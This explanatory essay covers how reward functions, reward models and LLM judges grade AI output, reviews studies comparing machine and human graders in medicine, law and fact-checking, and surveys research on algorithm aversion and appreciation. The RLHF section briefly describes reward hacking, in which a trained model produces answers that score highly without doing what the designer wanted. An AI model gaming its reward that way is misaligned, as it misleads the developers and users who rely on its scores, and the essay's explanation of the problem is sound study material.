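# Do people defer to automated evaluators that outperform them, and how reliably do people judge reward functions?

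## What are automated evaluators and reward functions, and where do people judge them?

An automated evaluator is a program that scores, ranks or judges the work of a person or an AI system. These programs mark essays, score job interviews, call tennis balls in or out, check code, and grade other AI systems during training. For example, a company building a chatbot shows paid raters two answers to the same question, and they click on the better one. After collecting many thousands of clicks, the company trains another program to predict them. That program can score any answer, including ones no rater has seen. Eventually the program and a rater disagree. The rater might pick an answer with a warm opening while the program gives a higher score to a drier one, and the developer then has to decide which judgement to use.

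Either the program or the person could be wrong. The program learned to grade by predicting people, but it could still grade better than one person because it draws on the clicks of many raters, so one rater's lapses have little effect. If most raters share a mistake, the program will probably share it too.

This case raises the questions of whether people rely on an automated evaluator once it outperforms them, and how well they can judge the grading rule, which in AI training is usually a reward function.

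### Reward, return and policy

The terms *reward function* and *policy* come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces them with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. At each step, the thermostat reads the temperature and turns the heater on or off. A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each step or outcome. Here it gives 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A policy is the rule the system uses to choose its actions. For example, the thermostat might learn the policy "heater on below 70°F, off otherwise."

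One recorded course of behaviour, as a sequence of states and actions, is a *trajectory*. Its *return* is the sum of the rewards along the way, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Suppose the room goes from 66 to 68 to 70 degrees. The rewards are 0, 1 and 1, and with γ = 0.9 the return is 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. If the room instead goes from 68 to 67 to 66, the rewards are 1, 0 and 0, and the return is 1. Training changes the policy to increase its expected return.

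Whatever the reward function leaves out has no influence on that training. The thermostat's reward has no term for wear on the heater, so a policy that switches the heater on and off every few seconds scores as well as one that does it twice an hour, even though the owner would not consider them equally good. Researchers therefore distinguish the reward from the *task metric*, the measure of success that the designer cares about. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to touch down between two flags. Its reward function adds up eight features of the flight, each with its own weight. The paper's task metric is much simpler, the share of landings with at least one leg on the pad.

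### How raters' choices become a reward

It is easy to write a reward function for controlling room temperature, or for games, which come with a score. *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues) contrasts these with self-driving cars, household robots and care robots, where a formula for the wanted behaviour is much harder to write. A formula for "a helpful answer" is at least as hard to write.

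Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the usual way around this. Kaufmann and colleagues argue that having a person score every action the system takes fails because people find it hard to give consistent numbers, their time is expensive, and training needs far more scores than they could supply. In RLHF, people instead label a small part of the system's behaviour, at their own pace and in a form that suits them, and a program trained on those labels scores the rest. That program is the *reward model*, a reward function learned from data, usually from human comparisons of outputs.

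For a chatbot, developers start with a language model that they have already trained on example answers to follow instructions. According to Lambert, there were roughly 10,000 of these examples for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method became standard.

**Sampling outputs.** The developers then collect prompts and have the model write two or more answers to each. They may also take answers from elsewhere. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the wider field, allows for pairs of answers written by either people or language models.

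Lambert favours answers from the model being trained or a closely related one, because models write differently and a reward model works best on text similar to what it was trained on.

**Collecting comparisons.** A rater reads the answers and marks a preference. Some early Anthropic work used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so raters could not mark a tie, while other interfaces offer five points with a tie at the centre. Developers usually discard the strength of the preference and keep only which answer won. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The winning answer is only better than the other one in its pair, and both may be wrong. Raters also disagree with one another and make mistakes, which go into the data.

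**Fitting the reward model.** The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that turns its reading of a prompt and an answer into a single number. To connect those numbers with the raters' choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

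$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a 50% probability that the rater picks A. A gap of 1 in A's favour gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice. With a gap of 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 otherwise. *RENEW* (2026) applies the same formula to comparisons of trajectories, but uses it to correct a learned simulation of an environment rather than to specify a goal.

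The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 4.2 on its own doesn't show that an answer is good. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so the comparisons also don't determine how scores on different prompts relate. The 73% is the predicted chance that a rater will choose A, not the chance that A is correct.

**Training the policy.** The chatbot is now the policy. It writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT's training used 31,000 prompts at this stage. Each complete answer usually gets one score, with no discounting, so reward and return are the same number.

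Developers normally subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with:

$$\text{expected reward} - \beta \times \text{distance from the starting model}$$

A larger β keeps the chatbot closer to its old behaviour. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and training hard against it can produce reward hacking, in which answers score highly without doing what the designer wanted. Developers can also sample new answers from the improved policy, collect new comparisons and repeat the process. Between rounds of labelling, the reward model grades the answers without anyone needing to check them.

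### Where else rewards come from

A reward model learned from ratings is only one source of reward, and what a person can inspect depends largely on the source. With a hand-written reward, like the thermostat's or Lunar Lander's, a designer can read the whole rule, including each feature and its weight. A learned reward model's rule is encoded in the weights of a neural network, so people mostly examine it through the scores it gives to particular answers.

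An *LLM judge* is a language model that developers have prompted or trained to grade outputs. Lambert reproduces an influential prompt for such a judge, with instructions to compare two answers for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, ignore their order and length, and finish with a verdict for one side or a tie. The instructions are in plain English, so anyone can read them, but they don't show how the model applies them.

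Developers can use an LLM judge's verdicts in place of human comparisons. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, people write a list of principles, and a language model picks which of two answers better fits a given principle. Developers then train the chatbot on these picks, much as they would on human ratings. People still influence the training through the principles, but they don't judge each pair of answers.

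When a program can check an answer, developers may do without a reward model. For the question "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?", a few lines of code extract the final answer and give a reward of 1 if it is 77. For a request to write a function that returns Fibonacci numbers, the check consists of unit tests, small programs that run the submitted code on inputs with known results. Lambert's example tests the inputs 0, 1 and 10. In the simplest scheme, the code earns 1 if every test passes and 0 if any fails, though some developers give partial credit. Whoever writes the tests decides what counts as correct code for training.

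Rubrics extend this approach to questions without a checkable answer. A *rubric* is a written list of criteria, often with points attached, that a person or a model uses to grade an output. One of Lambert's examples is a rubric for grading responses to a museum curator who asks for five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. Half of its ten items are hard rules, such as including exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period. The rest are looser principles, such as using "engaging language that stimulates curiosity". Two graders could more easily disagree about whether the language stimulates curiosity than about the number of artifacts.

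A language model can also write these lists. In another of the book's examples, a model receives a science question and a reference answer and drafts 7 to 20 criteria. It gives weights from 1 to 5 to the things a good response should contain, and −1 or −2 to common pitfalls. A person's only role in grading that question, if any, may be to review the draft.

### Grading, choosing a grader and judging the rule

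People make three different judgements around these systems, and discussions of whether "humans can evaluate AI" often run them together.

*Grading an output* means judging how good a piece of work is, as a rater does when comparing two chatbot answers or a teacher does when marking an essay. The grader has to know the subject and read the work carefully.

The developer in the opening case has to *choose whose grade to use*. A teacher has the same problem when a program's mark for an essay differs from her own. Adopting the program's mark is *deference*, and replacing it with her own decision is an *override*. The essay itself may not help her much, because she has already marked it. She needs to know how often she and the program have each been right about essays like this one.

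*Judging the function that produces the grades* means looking at a reward function, a set of tests or a rubric and asking how a system trained to maximise it would behave, including in ways nobody has seen yet. Someone could agree with every line of the thermostat's reward and still not foresee that the heater would keep clicking on and off.

The Lunar Lander study shows how much grading flights differs from judging a reward function. A domain expert, who was one of the paper's authors, watched 148 pairs of video clips and picked the better flight in each. Muslimani and colleagues then gave 11 reinforcement learning practitioners 15 of those pairs, along with descriptions and pseudocode for the eight reward features, and asked them to find weights that matched the expert's preferences. The practitioners could see the return that their weights gave each clip, so they could check whether the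 expert's favourite scored higher. Even with the expert's choices in front of them, they had to work out how eight numbers would combine over a whole flight into a rule that a system could learn from, while the expert had needed to recognise a good landing.

So a person may be good at one of these tasks and poor at another. A nurse may see that one of two answers about a drug dose is dangerous but not know whether a proposed rubric would generally reward safe answers. An engineer may spot a flaw in the rubric but be unable to tell which answer is safe. An administrator who can do neither might still choose well between the nurse and a grading program, given a reliable record of how each has done on cases where the right answer later became known. The nurse might choose worse than the administrator if confidence in her own judgment led her to dismiss that record.

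## How can anyone tell that a machine grades better than a person?

The administrator choosing between a nurse and a grading program needs to know how often each has been right. That requires a *ground truth*, an answer to check both the human and machine grades against. Answer keys are rare outside school tests, so researchers may wait for events to show which grade was right, use questions whose answers they already know, ask a panel of experts, or have someone recheck the cases where the graders disagree. Their choice of method greatly affects what the comparison can prove.

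### Where the right answer comes from

Bail decisions have an unusually clear ground truth. A judge predicts whether a defendant will appear for trial, a risk-scoring program can predict the same thing, and the court later learns whether released defendants appeared. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of this research, explains that the record still has gaps. Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have appeared. Judges may also jail people for reasons unrelated to the prediction, such as the seriousness of the crime, and it would be unfair to score those decisions as failed forecasts.

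A 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, discussed in a review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, tackles both problems. By law, the judges in the sample were to consider only the risk of flight or re-arrest. Courts assigned cases at random, and some judges were more lenient than others, so the researchers could use the defendants released by lenient judges to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. In simulations, following the algorithm cut crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. Even a model trained only to predict the judges' own decisions did better at reducing crime than the judges. So a program that learns from people's verdicts can outperform them, as the chatbot company in the opening case might hope. But this result is specific to the models tested. In another study from the same review, the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score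 used in American courts, misclassified more defendants than the judges did.

Usually, no later event shows whether an LLM judge graded an essay correctly, but researchers can still test the judge on items with known answers. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) used this method with claims from AI-written research reports. The researchers changed real sentences to introduce errors, for example by reversing cause and effect, and confirmed by hand that each change had made the sentence wrong. They then hid the altered sentences among the claims they gave to experts. Confirming a planted error takes far less expertise than finding one. The test shows who is right on the planted items, though natural errors may be subtler or of a different kind.

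Even a factual question can need a date and an agreed set of sources before it has one right answer. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, had professional annotators check 1,913 claims from chatbot answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. The answers to 46% of the questions could change over time, so the researchers attached a date to the claims. They also fixed which websites counted as evidence. Without those rules, a person and a machine who consulted different sites on different days could disagree without either making a mistake. The annotators also marked which claims directly answered the question. Only a quarter did, and all six language models checked these less accurately than the other claims. A fact-checker can therefore have a good overall score while doing worst on the claims that matter most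 to the reader.

When nobody knows the right answer in advance, a machine's grades can be compared with the consensus of a panel of experts. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the company Forum AI, describes experts rating AI-written news answers for neutrality and source quality. A senior expert settles disagreements, and a larger group settles deeper ones, by vote if necessary. The company's automated judge had an F1 score of 0.86 against the experts' consensus on neutrality, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms.

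Agreement with a panel of experts is evidence that a machine judge can imitate the panel. It can't show that the machine is better than the panel, because the test treats the panel's verdict as correct by definition. A machine that caught something all of the experts had missed would be marked wrong. But the test can show that a machine comes closer to the consensus than one expert working alone, which is useful to know if the machine would replace one expert.

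The choice of raters also matters. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) reports that an LLM judge of chatbot flattery agreed well with the consensus of five human raters (κ = 0.78, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). But the raters, who included Keough and three family members, agreed much less with one another. Keough treats the result as a consistency check, not as independent ground truth.

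The remaining option is to look at the cases where two graders disagree. If both give the same verdict on a right-or-wrong question, they are either both right or both wrong, and the item adds equally to their scores. So

$$\text{machine's accuracy} - \text{person's accuracy} = \text{share only the machine got right} - \text{share only the person got right}$$

An adjudicator who decides the cases where two graders disagree, ideally without knowing which grader gave which verdict, can find out which grader is better, but not how good either one is. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses adjudication to compare two LLM judges, JEV and GPT-6 Astra. A person re-examined the disputed items without seeing the benchmark's labels. On one benchmark, JudgeBench, the judges disagreed on 69 items. The person sided with GPT-6 on 57 and with JEV on one, and reached no clear decision on the other 11.

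The adjudicator has to be able to judge the disputed cases well. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), a consensus of LLM judges differed from a human grader on 121 of 1,000 proofs. A stronger model regraded 40 of these and agreed with the human slightly more often than with the consensus. But some disputes were about convention, such as whether a contestant may cite a classical theorem without proving it, and being better at mathematics doesn't settle those.

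Auditing only the cases where a machine disagrees with the answer key can also mislead. Huang and colleagues report that their fact-checker's estimated accuracy on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, rose from 84.6% to 94.7% after they audited such cases. Many of the labels may well have been wrong, but this kind of audit can only raise the machine's score, because nobody checks the items where the machine matched a wrong label. *JEV-as-a-Judge* also has the person check a sample of items on which both judges matched the labels, which can catch some of these errors.

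### Why agreement with people is not enough

Most papers on LLM judges report how often the judge and a person give the same verdict. This is easier to measure than which of them grades better, but it can't show that the judge is better.

Suppose two raters sort answers into good and bad. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, meaning that one rater's mistake makes the other's no more likely. They are both right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of items and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Because there are only two possible verdicts, they also agree when both are wrong, so they agree on 68% of items. A machine that is right 90% of the time, again with independent errors, agrees with each rater on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of items.

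So the more accurate machine agrees with the raters more often than they agree with each other. But 74% agreement does not by itself show that a machine is a better grader, because a machine that is right only 70% of the time can also reach 74% if it tends to repeat the raters' mistakes. Each rater gets 20 items in 100 wrong. With independent errors, the weaker machine would be wrong on 6 of those 20. If it is wrong on 12 of them instead, it agrees with the rater on 74 items in 100, the same as the more accurate machine.

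| Compared with a rater who is right on 80 items in 100 | Both right | Both wrong | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second rater, 80% accurate, independent errors | 64 | 4 | 68% |
| Machine, 90% accurate, independent errors | 72 | 2 | 74% |
| Machine, 70% accurate, shared errors | 62 | 12 | 74% |
| Perfect machine | 80 | 0 | 80% |

Very high agreement with a fallible rater limits how much more accurate than the rater a machine can be. If a rater grades 80 of 100 items correctly, a perfect machine would agree with the rater on only those 80. A machine that agreed on 95 would have to share at least 15 of the rater's 20 mistakes, so it could grade at most 85 items correctly.

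LLM judges do share errors, at least with one another. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines 92 verdicts that a judge called Jev Noul got wrong on HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark of medical conversations. Three other LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, against a baseline of 27.5%. Pooling judges helps when they make different mistakes, but here the middle verdict of several judges was never significantly more accurate than the best single judge's. Some of these "errors" might be correct verdicts that the benchmark mislabeled, and the overlap alone doesn't show which.

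Agreement is also misleading when most verdicts are the same. *MAM-AI* (2026), which tests a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, compares five candidates for its LLM judge on 6,853 HealthBench items for which physicians had decided whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians' verdict was "met" on about 77% of items, so a judge that always answered "met" would agree with them that often without catching a single failure. For this reason, the paper gives a separate figure for the "not met" items.

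### How LLM judges compare with experts

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) compares human and machine grading of professional work, such as reports, spreadsheets and presentations, from 44 occupations. Experts from the relevant occupation ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, some by people and some by AI models. Each comparison took over an hour on average. OpenAI's researchers also trained a model based on GPT-5 to grade in the experts' style. Two experts agreed 71% of the time, and the model agreed with an expert 66% of the time (a tie against a win counts as half an agreement).

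The baseline is how often one expert agrees with another, rather than with a panel. The five-point gap could mean that the automated grader is less accurate, or that experts share habits of judgement that it lacks. There is some reason to suspect the grader, because it agreed with experts less often on work by capable OpenAI models, which fits earlier evidence that language models favour their own output. But a single expert's verdict isn't very reliable either. When Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts re-examine work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's, those experts preferred GPT-5's version in 23% of their ratings. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend expert grading and don't consider the automated grader a full substitute.

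Medicine has more of these comparisons than most fields. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, assembled 9,217 physician scores from seven studies, covering answers by 160 clinicians and nine AI models. They had eight language models grade answers from five clinical tasks using the published rubrics. This does not test whether the rubrics themselves are good. The table shows the best proprietary model on each task, with agreement between physicians as the baseline.

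| Task | Best judge | Judge and physician agree | Two physicians agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM Healer cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 77% |
| Emergency department cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 88% |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 67% |
| NEJM case conferences | GPT-5 | 87% | 92% |
| Grey Matters management cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | 84% | 95% |

On three tasks, the best machine judge agreed with physicians slightly more often than the physicians agreed with each other. This could happen if the judge were more accurate than the physicians and made independent errors, or if it were less accurate and shared their errors. The table also makes the machines look better than they were, because it picks the best judge for each task after the results are known. On the landmark cases, Gemini reached 68%, while Claude and GPT-5 reached only 28–30%. No model was consistently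 strict, either. Claude gave the case conferences a mean score of 71%, compared with the physicians' 88%, but was more generous than the physicians on the emergency cases. A hospital would have needed physicians to grade some cases before it could tell which judge to use.

Buckley and colleagues closed much of the gap by training a smaller model on physicians' scores for 2 to 46 cases per task. On the case conferences, it reached 92% agreement with physicians, matching their agreement with each other. This is useful for reproducing what a particular group of physicians would have said, but it isn't evidence of better judgement, and the model can pick up the physicians' faults. The researchers suspect that one of its generous verdicts came from learning to copy a lenient physician's grading. Agreement with physicians may also fall once developers train an AI system to get high scores from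 the model.

Other medical studies give mixed results. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites one in which the ratings of more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of AI evaluators, and another in which the best of five LLM judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of online consultations in China, reports a more favourable result. Across 1,797 rubric criteria, three LLM judges agreed with a physician panel about as often as they agreed with one another, though this is a weak baseline if the judges share errors. The judges and physicians disagreed mostly about merits, which physicians seem to have credited more readily, and much less about faults.

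*ClinConsensus* (2026) has a better human baseline, in which two separate groups of physicians each made 82,500 decisions on the same rubric items. The physicians largely agreed, but the level of agreement varied. Some of the harder cases were answers that sounded plausible but left important details implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. One physician might give credit for an implied warning that another would want stated explicitly. Unless the rubric specifies whether implied warnings count, there may be no correct grade for a machine to give.

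### The "superhuman" fact-checker

In *Long-form factuality in large language models*, Wei and colleagues (2024) made an early claim that a machine rater was "superhuman". Their program, SAFE, splits a long answer into individual facts, searches Google for each one and checks whether the results support it. SAFE outperformed crowdsourced annotators. This comparison is relevant to a developer who would otherwise hire crowd workers, but it doesn't show that SAFE is better than a specialist or several careful people working together.

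Later tests of SAFE were less favorable. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), three annotators with full internet access checked 786 facts from AI-written biographies, and SAFE matched their majority verdict 84.48% of the time. This is decent agreement with a small panel, but the test couldn't have shown that SAFE was more accurate than the panel, because it treated the majority verdict as the truth. *VeriFact* (2025) identifies a problem in an earlier step, when SAFE splits an answer into individual facts. Four annotators reviewed 451 facts that SAFE had extracted and found 12.68% of them incomplete. SAFE also missed an average of 1.24 facts per answer, which it therefore couldn't grade.

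SAFE did much worse on specialist material. On Huang and colleagues' benchmark of claims from research reports, it was right 55.9% of the time and accepted only 40.6% of the supported claims. The researchers' own fact-checker scored highest, at 83.4%, but the comparison may favour it somewhat because experts had revised the benchmark's labels after seeing the verdicts and arguments of several programs, including that fact-checker.

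The same study does directly compare experts with a program whose verdicts they later reviewed. The experts, all at PhD level, checked claims in fields where they had published, and they knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests. On the claims with known answers, they were right only 60.8% of the time. The paper's breakdown of these claims implies that the program was right on about 73%. The program was right and the expert wrong on 28% of the claims, while the reverse was true on 16%, so the program led by 12 points.

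The program and the experts agreed on only about 56% of these claims, close to the 55% that independent errors would produce. The program was more accurate than the experts on this test, but anyone who looked only at agreement would have thought it was poor.

But 120 of the 143 claims with known answers in the benchmark's test set were planted errors, so a program that rejected every claim would have been right 84% of the time and beaten both. SAFE's tendency to reject true claims would have lowered its score very little on this test. The result is good evidence that SAFE was better at a test made up mostly of errors, but much weaker evidence about ordinary reports, where most claims are true and a checker also has to recognise them as true.

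## Do people still prefer human judgement after a machine has done better?

A program that grades better than people is useful only if people are willing to rely on it. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies comparing clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs the facts of a case, with statistical prediction, in which a formula combines them. The formulas were better at predicting outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations. In 2000 Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies of health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average.

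Many experts kept using their own judgement, and for decades the explanations were mostly anecdotal. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran experiments in which people bet money on either a person or a statistical model. They used the term "algorithm aversion" for choosing human judgement over an algorithm that people know, or have seen, to be more accurate.

### Betting on a model or on oneself

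In the first of their five studies, 361 people, mostly in their early twenties, played a business school's admissions officer. They read eight facts about a real former applicant, such as test scores, interview quality and work experience, and predicted what percentage of classmates turned out less successful than that student. The measure of success combined grades, the respect of fellow students, the prestige of the first employer and career progress after two years. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts, as an automated evaluator might score a job applicant.

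The researchers randomly divided people into four groups. The first made practice forecasts for 15 students and learned each student's true result after forecasting it. The second only watched the model's forecasts, each followed by the student's true result. The third made their own forecasts, then saw the model's forecast alongside the true result. The fourth, a control group, had no practice.

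Everyone then forecast ten new students, with $1 paid for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. Before starting, they chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for all ten rounds. People would have earned $1.78 on average by using the model's forecasts, compared with $1.38 by using their own.

The other studies changed parts of this design. In two of them, people ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers, using clues such as population and the number of major airports. They bet on a single state, and the bet paid $1 minus 15 cents for each rank they were off. In Study 4, each person saw exactly what someone in Study 1 had seen, then chose between the model and that earlier participant.

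| Study | Forecast | Participants | Alternative to the model | Average error, model | Average error, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Student success | 361 | Own forecasts | 22.1 percentiles | 26.6 percentiles |
| 2 | Student success | 206 | Own forecasts | 22.6 percentiles | 28.6 percentiles |
| 3a | Airline passengers | 410 | Own forecast | 4.5 ranks | 8.9 ranks |
| 3b | Airline passengers | 1,036 | Own forecast | 4.3 ranks | 8.3 ranks |
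| 4 | Student success | 354 | Another participant's forecasts | 22.0 percentiles | 26.6 percentiles |

Seeing the model's forecasts made people less willing to bet on it in all four studies that had a comparison group (Study 2 had none, because everyone saw both the human and the model forecasts). Across the five studies, 741 people saw both sets of forecasts, and 610 of them had seen the model do better in the practice rounds. Even these 610 chose the model less often than people who had never seen its forecasts, though in Study 3a the difference could have been due to chance.

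The size of the effect varied a great deal. Based on the test statistics that Dietvorst and colleagues report, the gap between people who saw both sets of forecasts and people who never saw the model's was at most about 41 percentage points in Study 1 and 24 in Study 4, but only 13 and 16 in the airline studies, where people made almost twice the model's error. So seeing the model make errors may put people off less when it clearly outperforms them. The studies can't confirm this, because participants in the airline studies also bet on one forecast instead of ten and were online workers instead of visitors to a university laboratory. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that a large enough lead would win people over. They also disclose that similar studies they ran before Study 3a had given weaker results, which is why they repeated Study 3a with over 1,000 people.

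### Why errors hurt the model more

People rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5. In Study 1, people with no practice gave the model 3.04 and themselves 2.70, while people who had seen both perform gave the model 2.63 and themselves 2.66. The second group lost confidence only in the model, even though they had seen themselves make larger errors on average. In all four studies with comparison groups, seeing the model perform lowered confidence in it, but confidence in the human forecaster fell significantly after people saw that forecaster perform only in Study 4.

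After seeing the model's errors, people were still about as confident in it as in the human. But most people who were equally confident in the two bet on the human. So it seems most people would bet on the model only if they were more confident in it than in the human, and seeing its errors removed that extra confidence.

People's expectations had also been much too high. In Study 3b, people with no practice expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to rank 17 right themselves. The true figures were 6 and 2. People who had seen both perform still expected about 16 and 9. On this measure, estimates of the model and of themselves both fell by roughly half, so people didn't learn only from the model's mistakes. Some of their lost confidence in the model was justified, because it was much less accurate than they had expected, but they were wrong to stop betting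 on it while it was still more accurate than they were.

In the 2015 data, people in every group thought the model more likely than the human to get a forecast exactly right. This didn't support an old explanation of algorithm aversion, that people expect an algorithm to err but think a human might be perfect. Among people in Study 3b who thought the model more likely to be exactly right, a majority bet on it even after seeing it perform, though the share was lower (55%) than among those who hadn't seen it perform (63%).

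Dietvorst later returned to the subject of perfect forecasts with Soaham Bharti, in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains Because They Have Diminishing Sensitivity*. Their nine studies, with 4,820 participants, support the idea that each extra unit of error bothers people less than the one before. For example, an increase in error from 0 to 2 would bother people more than an increase from 10 to 12.

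People could prefer a less accurate human forecaster if their disappointment grows more slowly than the error. Suppose someone's disappointment is the square root of the error. An algorithm that is always off by 4 causes a disappointment of 2 every time. A human forecaster is exactly right half the time and off by 9 the other half. The human's average error is higher, at 4.5, but the average disappointment is only 1.5, so this person would prefer the human.

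According to Chicago Booth, Dietvorst's business school, participants would pay more for a forecasting model with a better chance of being perfect than for others with the same average performance and expected earnings. In other experiments, the researchers made the outcome harder to predict. The algorithm always followed the best possible strategy, but its chance of a perfect forecast fell as uncertainty rose, and more people chose their own forecasts. They did so even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average, because they thought their own forecasts were more likely to be perfect.

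That belief is the opposite of what people reported in 2015, and the difference in tasks may explain it. A variable forecaster, who is sometimes exact and often far off, can be the right choice when only an exact answer wins a prize, but a poor one when average error matters, as it does for a firm that has to stock a warehouse every quarter. Grading hundreds of essays is more like stocking the warehouse, because getting one student's mark exactly right doesn't make up for getting another's badly wrong.

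Dietvorst has also found that people compare an algorithm's performance with a goal instead of with their own performance. In an experiment described in a separate Chicago Booth article, people believed that an algorithm would outperform them but kept their own forecasts after learning that it usually missed their performance target. Dietvorst argues that people treat human judgement as the default and ask whether the algorithm is good enough to replace it, when they should ask whether it is better. For example, a teacher who wants 95% accuracy might reject a marking program that is right 80% of the time without asking whether her own marks are right that often.

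In Study 2 of the 2015 paper, some participants earned $1 for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, a much easier target than 5 percentiles. They were less likely to choose the model than people paid under the other two schemes. They were about as confident in the model as the others were, but more confident in themselves. They seem to have thought their own judgement was good enough for the easier target.

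### Letting people adjust the machine

If people dislike giving up all control, they might accept a model when they can keep a little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) by asking 288 people to predict high school students' scores on a maths test. Everyone learned that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some then had to choose between using the model for all 20 forecasts and not using it at all. Others, if they chose the model, could change each of its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, or overrule any 10 of the 20.

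When participants couldn't change the model's forecasts, 32% chose to use it. When they could adjust every forecast a little, 76% chose it, and 73% did when they could overrule half of the forecasts. In a repeat of the experiment with the airline task and 1,040 online participants, the corresponding shares were 47%, 75% and 77%.

A third study, with 816 people, varied how far they could move each forecast.

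| Permitted change to each forecast | Chose the model | Average change by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | None |
| Up to 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| Up to 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

People were almost as likely to choose the model when they could move its forecasts by only 2 percentiles as when they could move them by 10. They didn't use all of the freedom they had, so their forecasts stayed close to the model's and were more accurate on average than those of the group that couldn't adjust it. Letting people overrule half of the forecasts worked less reliably. In the airline study, this option led the most people to choose the model, but they were no more accurate than the group without it, partly because some of them changed the model's forecasts by a lot.

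The researchers then found that people who had been free to modify a model's forecasts were more satisfied with the process, more tolerant of its errors and more likely to choose it again after feedback.

Letting teachers change each mark by up to two points might be an easy way for a school to get them to accept a marking program. But the marks would stay almost the same, so the program's serious mistakes would remain. If it gave 40 to an essay worth 70, the teacher could only raise the mark to 42.

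These experiments are also weaker evidence of algorithm aversion than they appear, because the researchers told people the model's average error but not their own. An average error of 17.5 percentiles sounds bad to someone who doesn't know they would do worse. In the first three studies, people who rejected the model may not have known that it was better, because nobody had given them evidence of that.

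### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. Algorithm appreciation means giving the same advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm. To measure it, the researchers asked people for an estimate, gave them some advice and let them revise. The weight of advice is how far the person moved towards the advice, as a share of the distance they could have moved:

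$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Suppose someone guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 143 pounds, and the advice is 163. If their final answer is 149, they have moved 6 of the 20 pounds towards the advice, giving it a weight of 30%. If their final answer is 152, they have given it a weight of 45%. People usually move only 30–35% of the way towards another person's advice, although they would generally be more accurate if they went halfway.

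The first experiment, with 202 people, used this photograph task. Everybody received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was the average guess from an earlier group and one pound below the man's real weight. The researchers told some participants that it came from the earlier group and others that it came from an algorithm. People gave the advice a weight of 30% when they thought it came from other people and 45% when they thought it came from an algorithm.

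Logg and colleagues then chose tasks that seemed less suitable for algorithms. When 215 people predicted where songs would place on the Billboard chart, they gave the same advice a weight of 21% when it was labelled as human and 37% when it was labelled as an algorithm's. Another 286 people predicted how attractive and funny a stranger would find someone, and how much the stranger would enjoy a date with them. They gave the advice a weight of 26% under the human label and 38% under the algorithm label. The researchers also asked 119 academics, recruited mainly through the mailing list of a society for the study of judgement, to guess the results of the dating experiment. The academics expected people to favour human advice by 14 percentage points, but people had favoured the algorithm by about 11.

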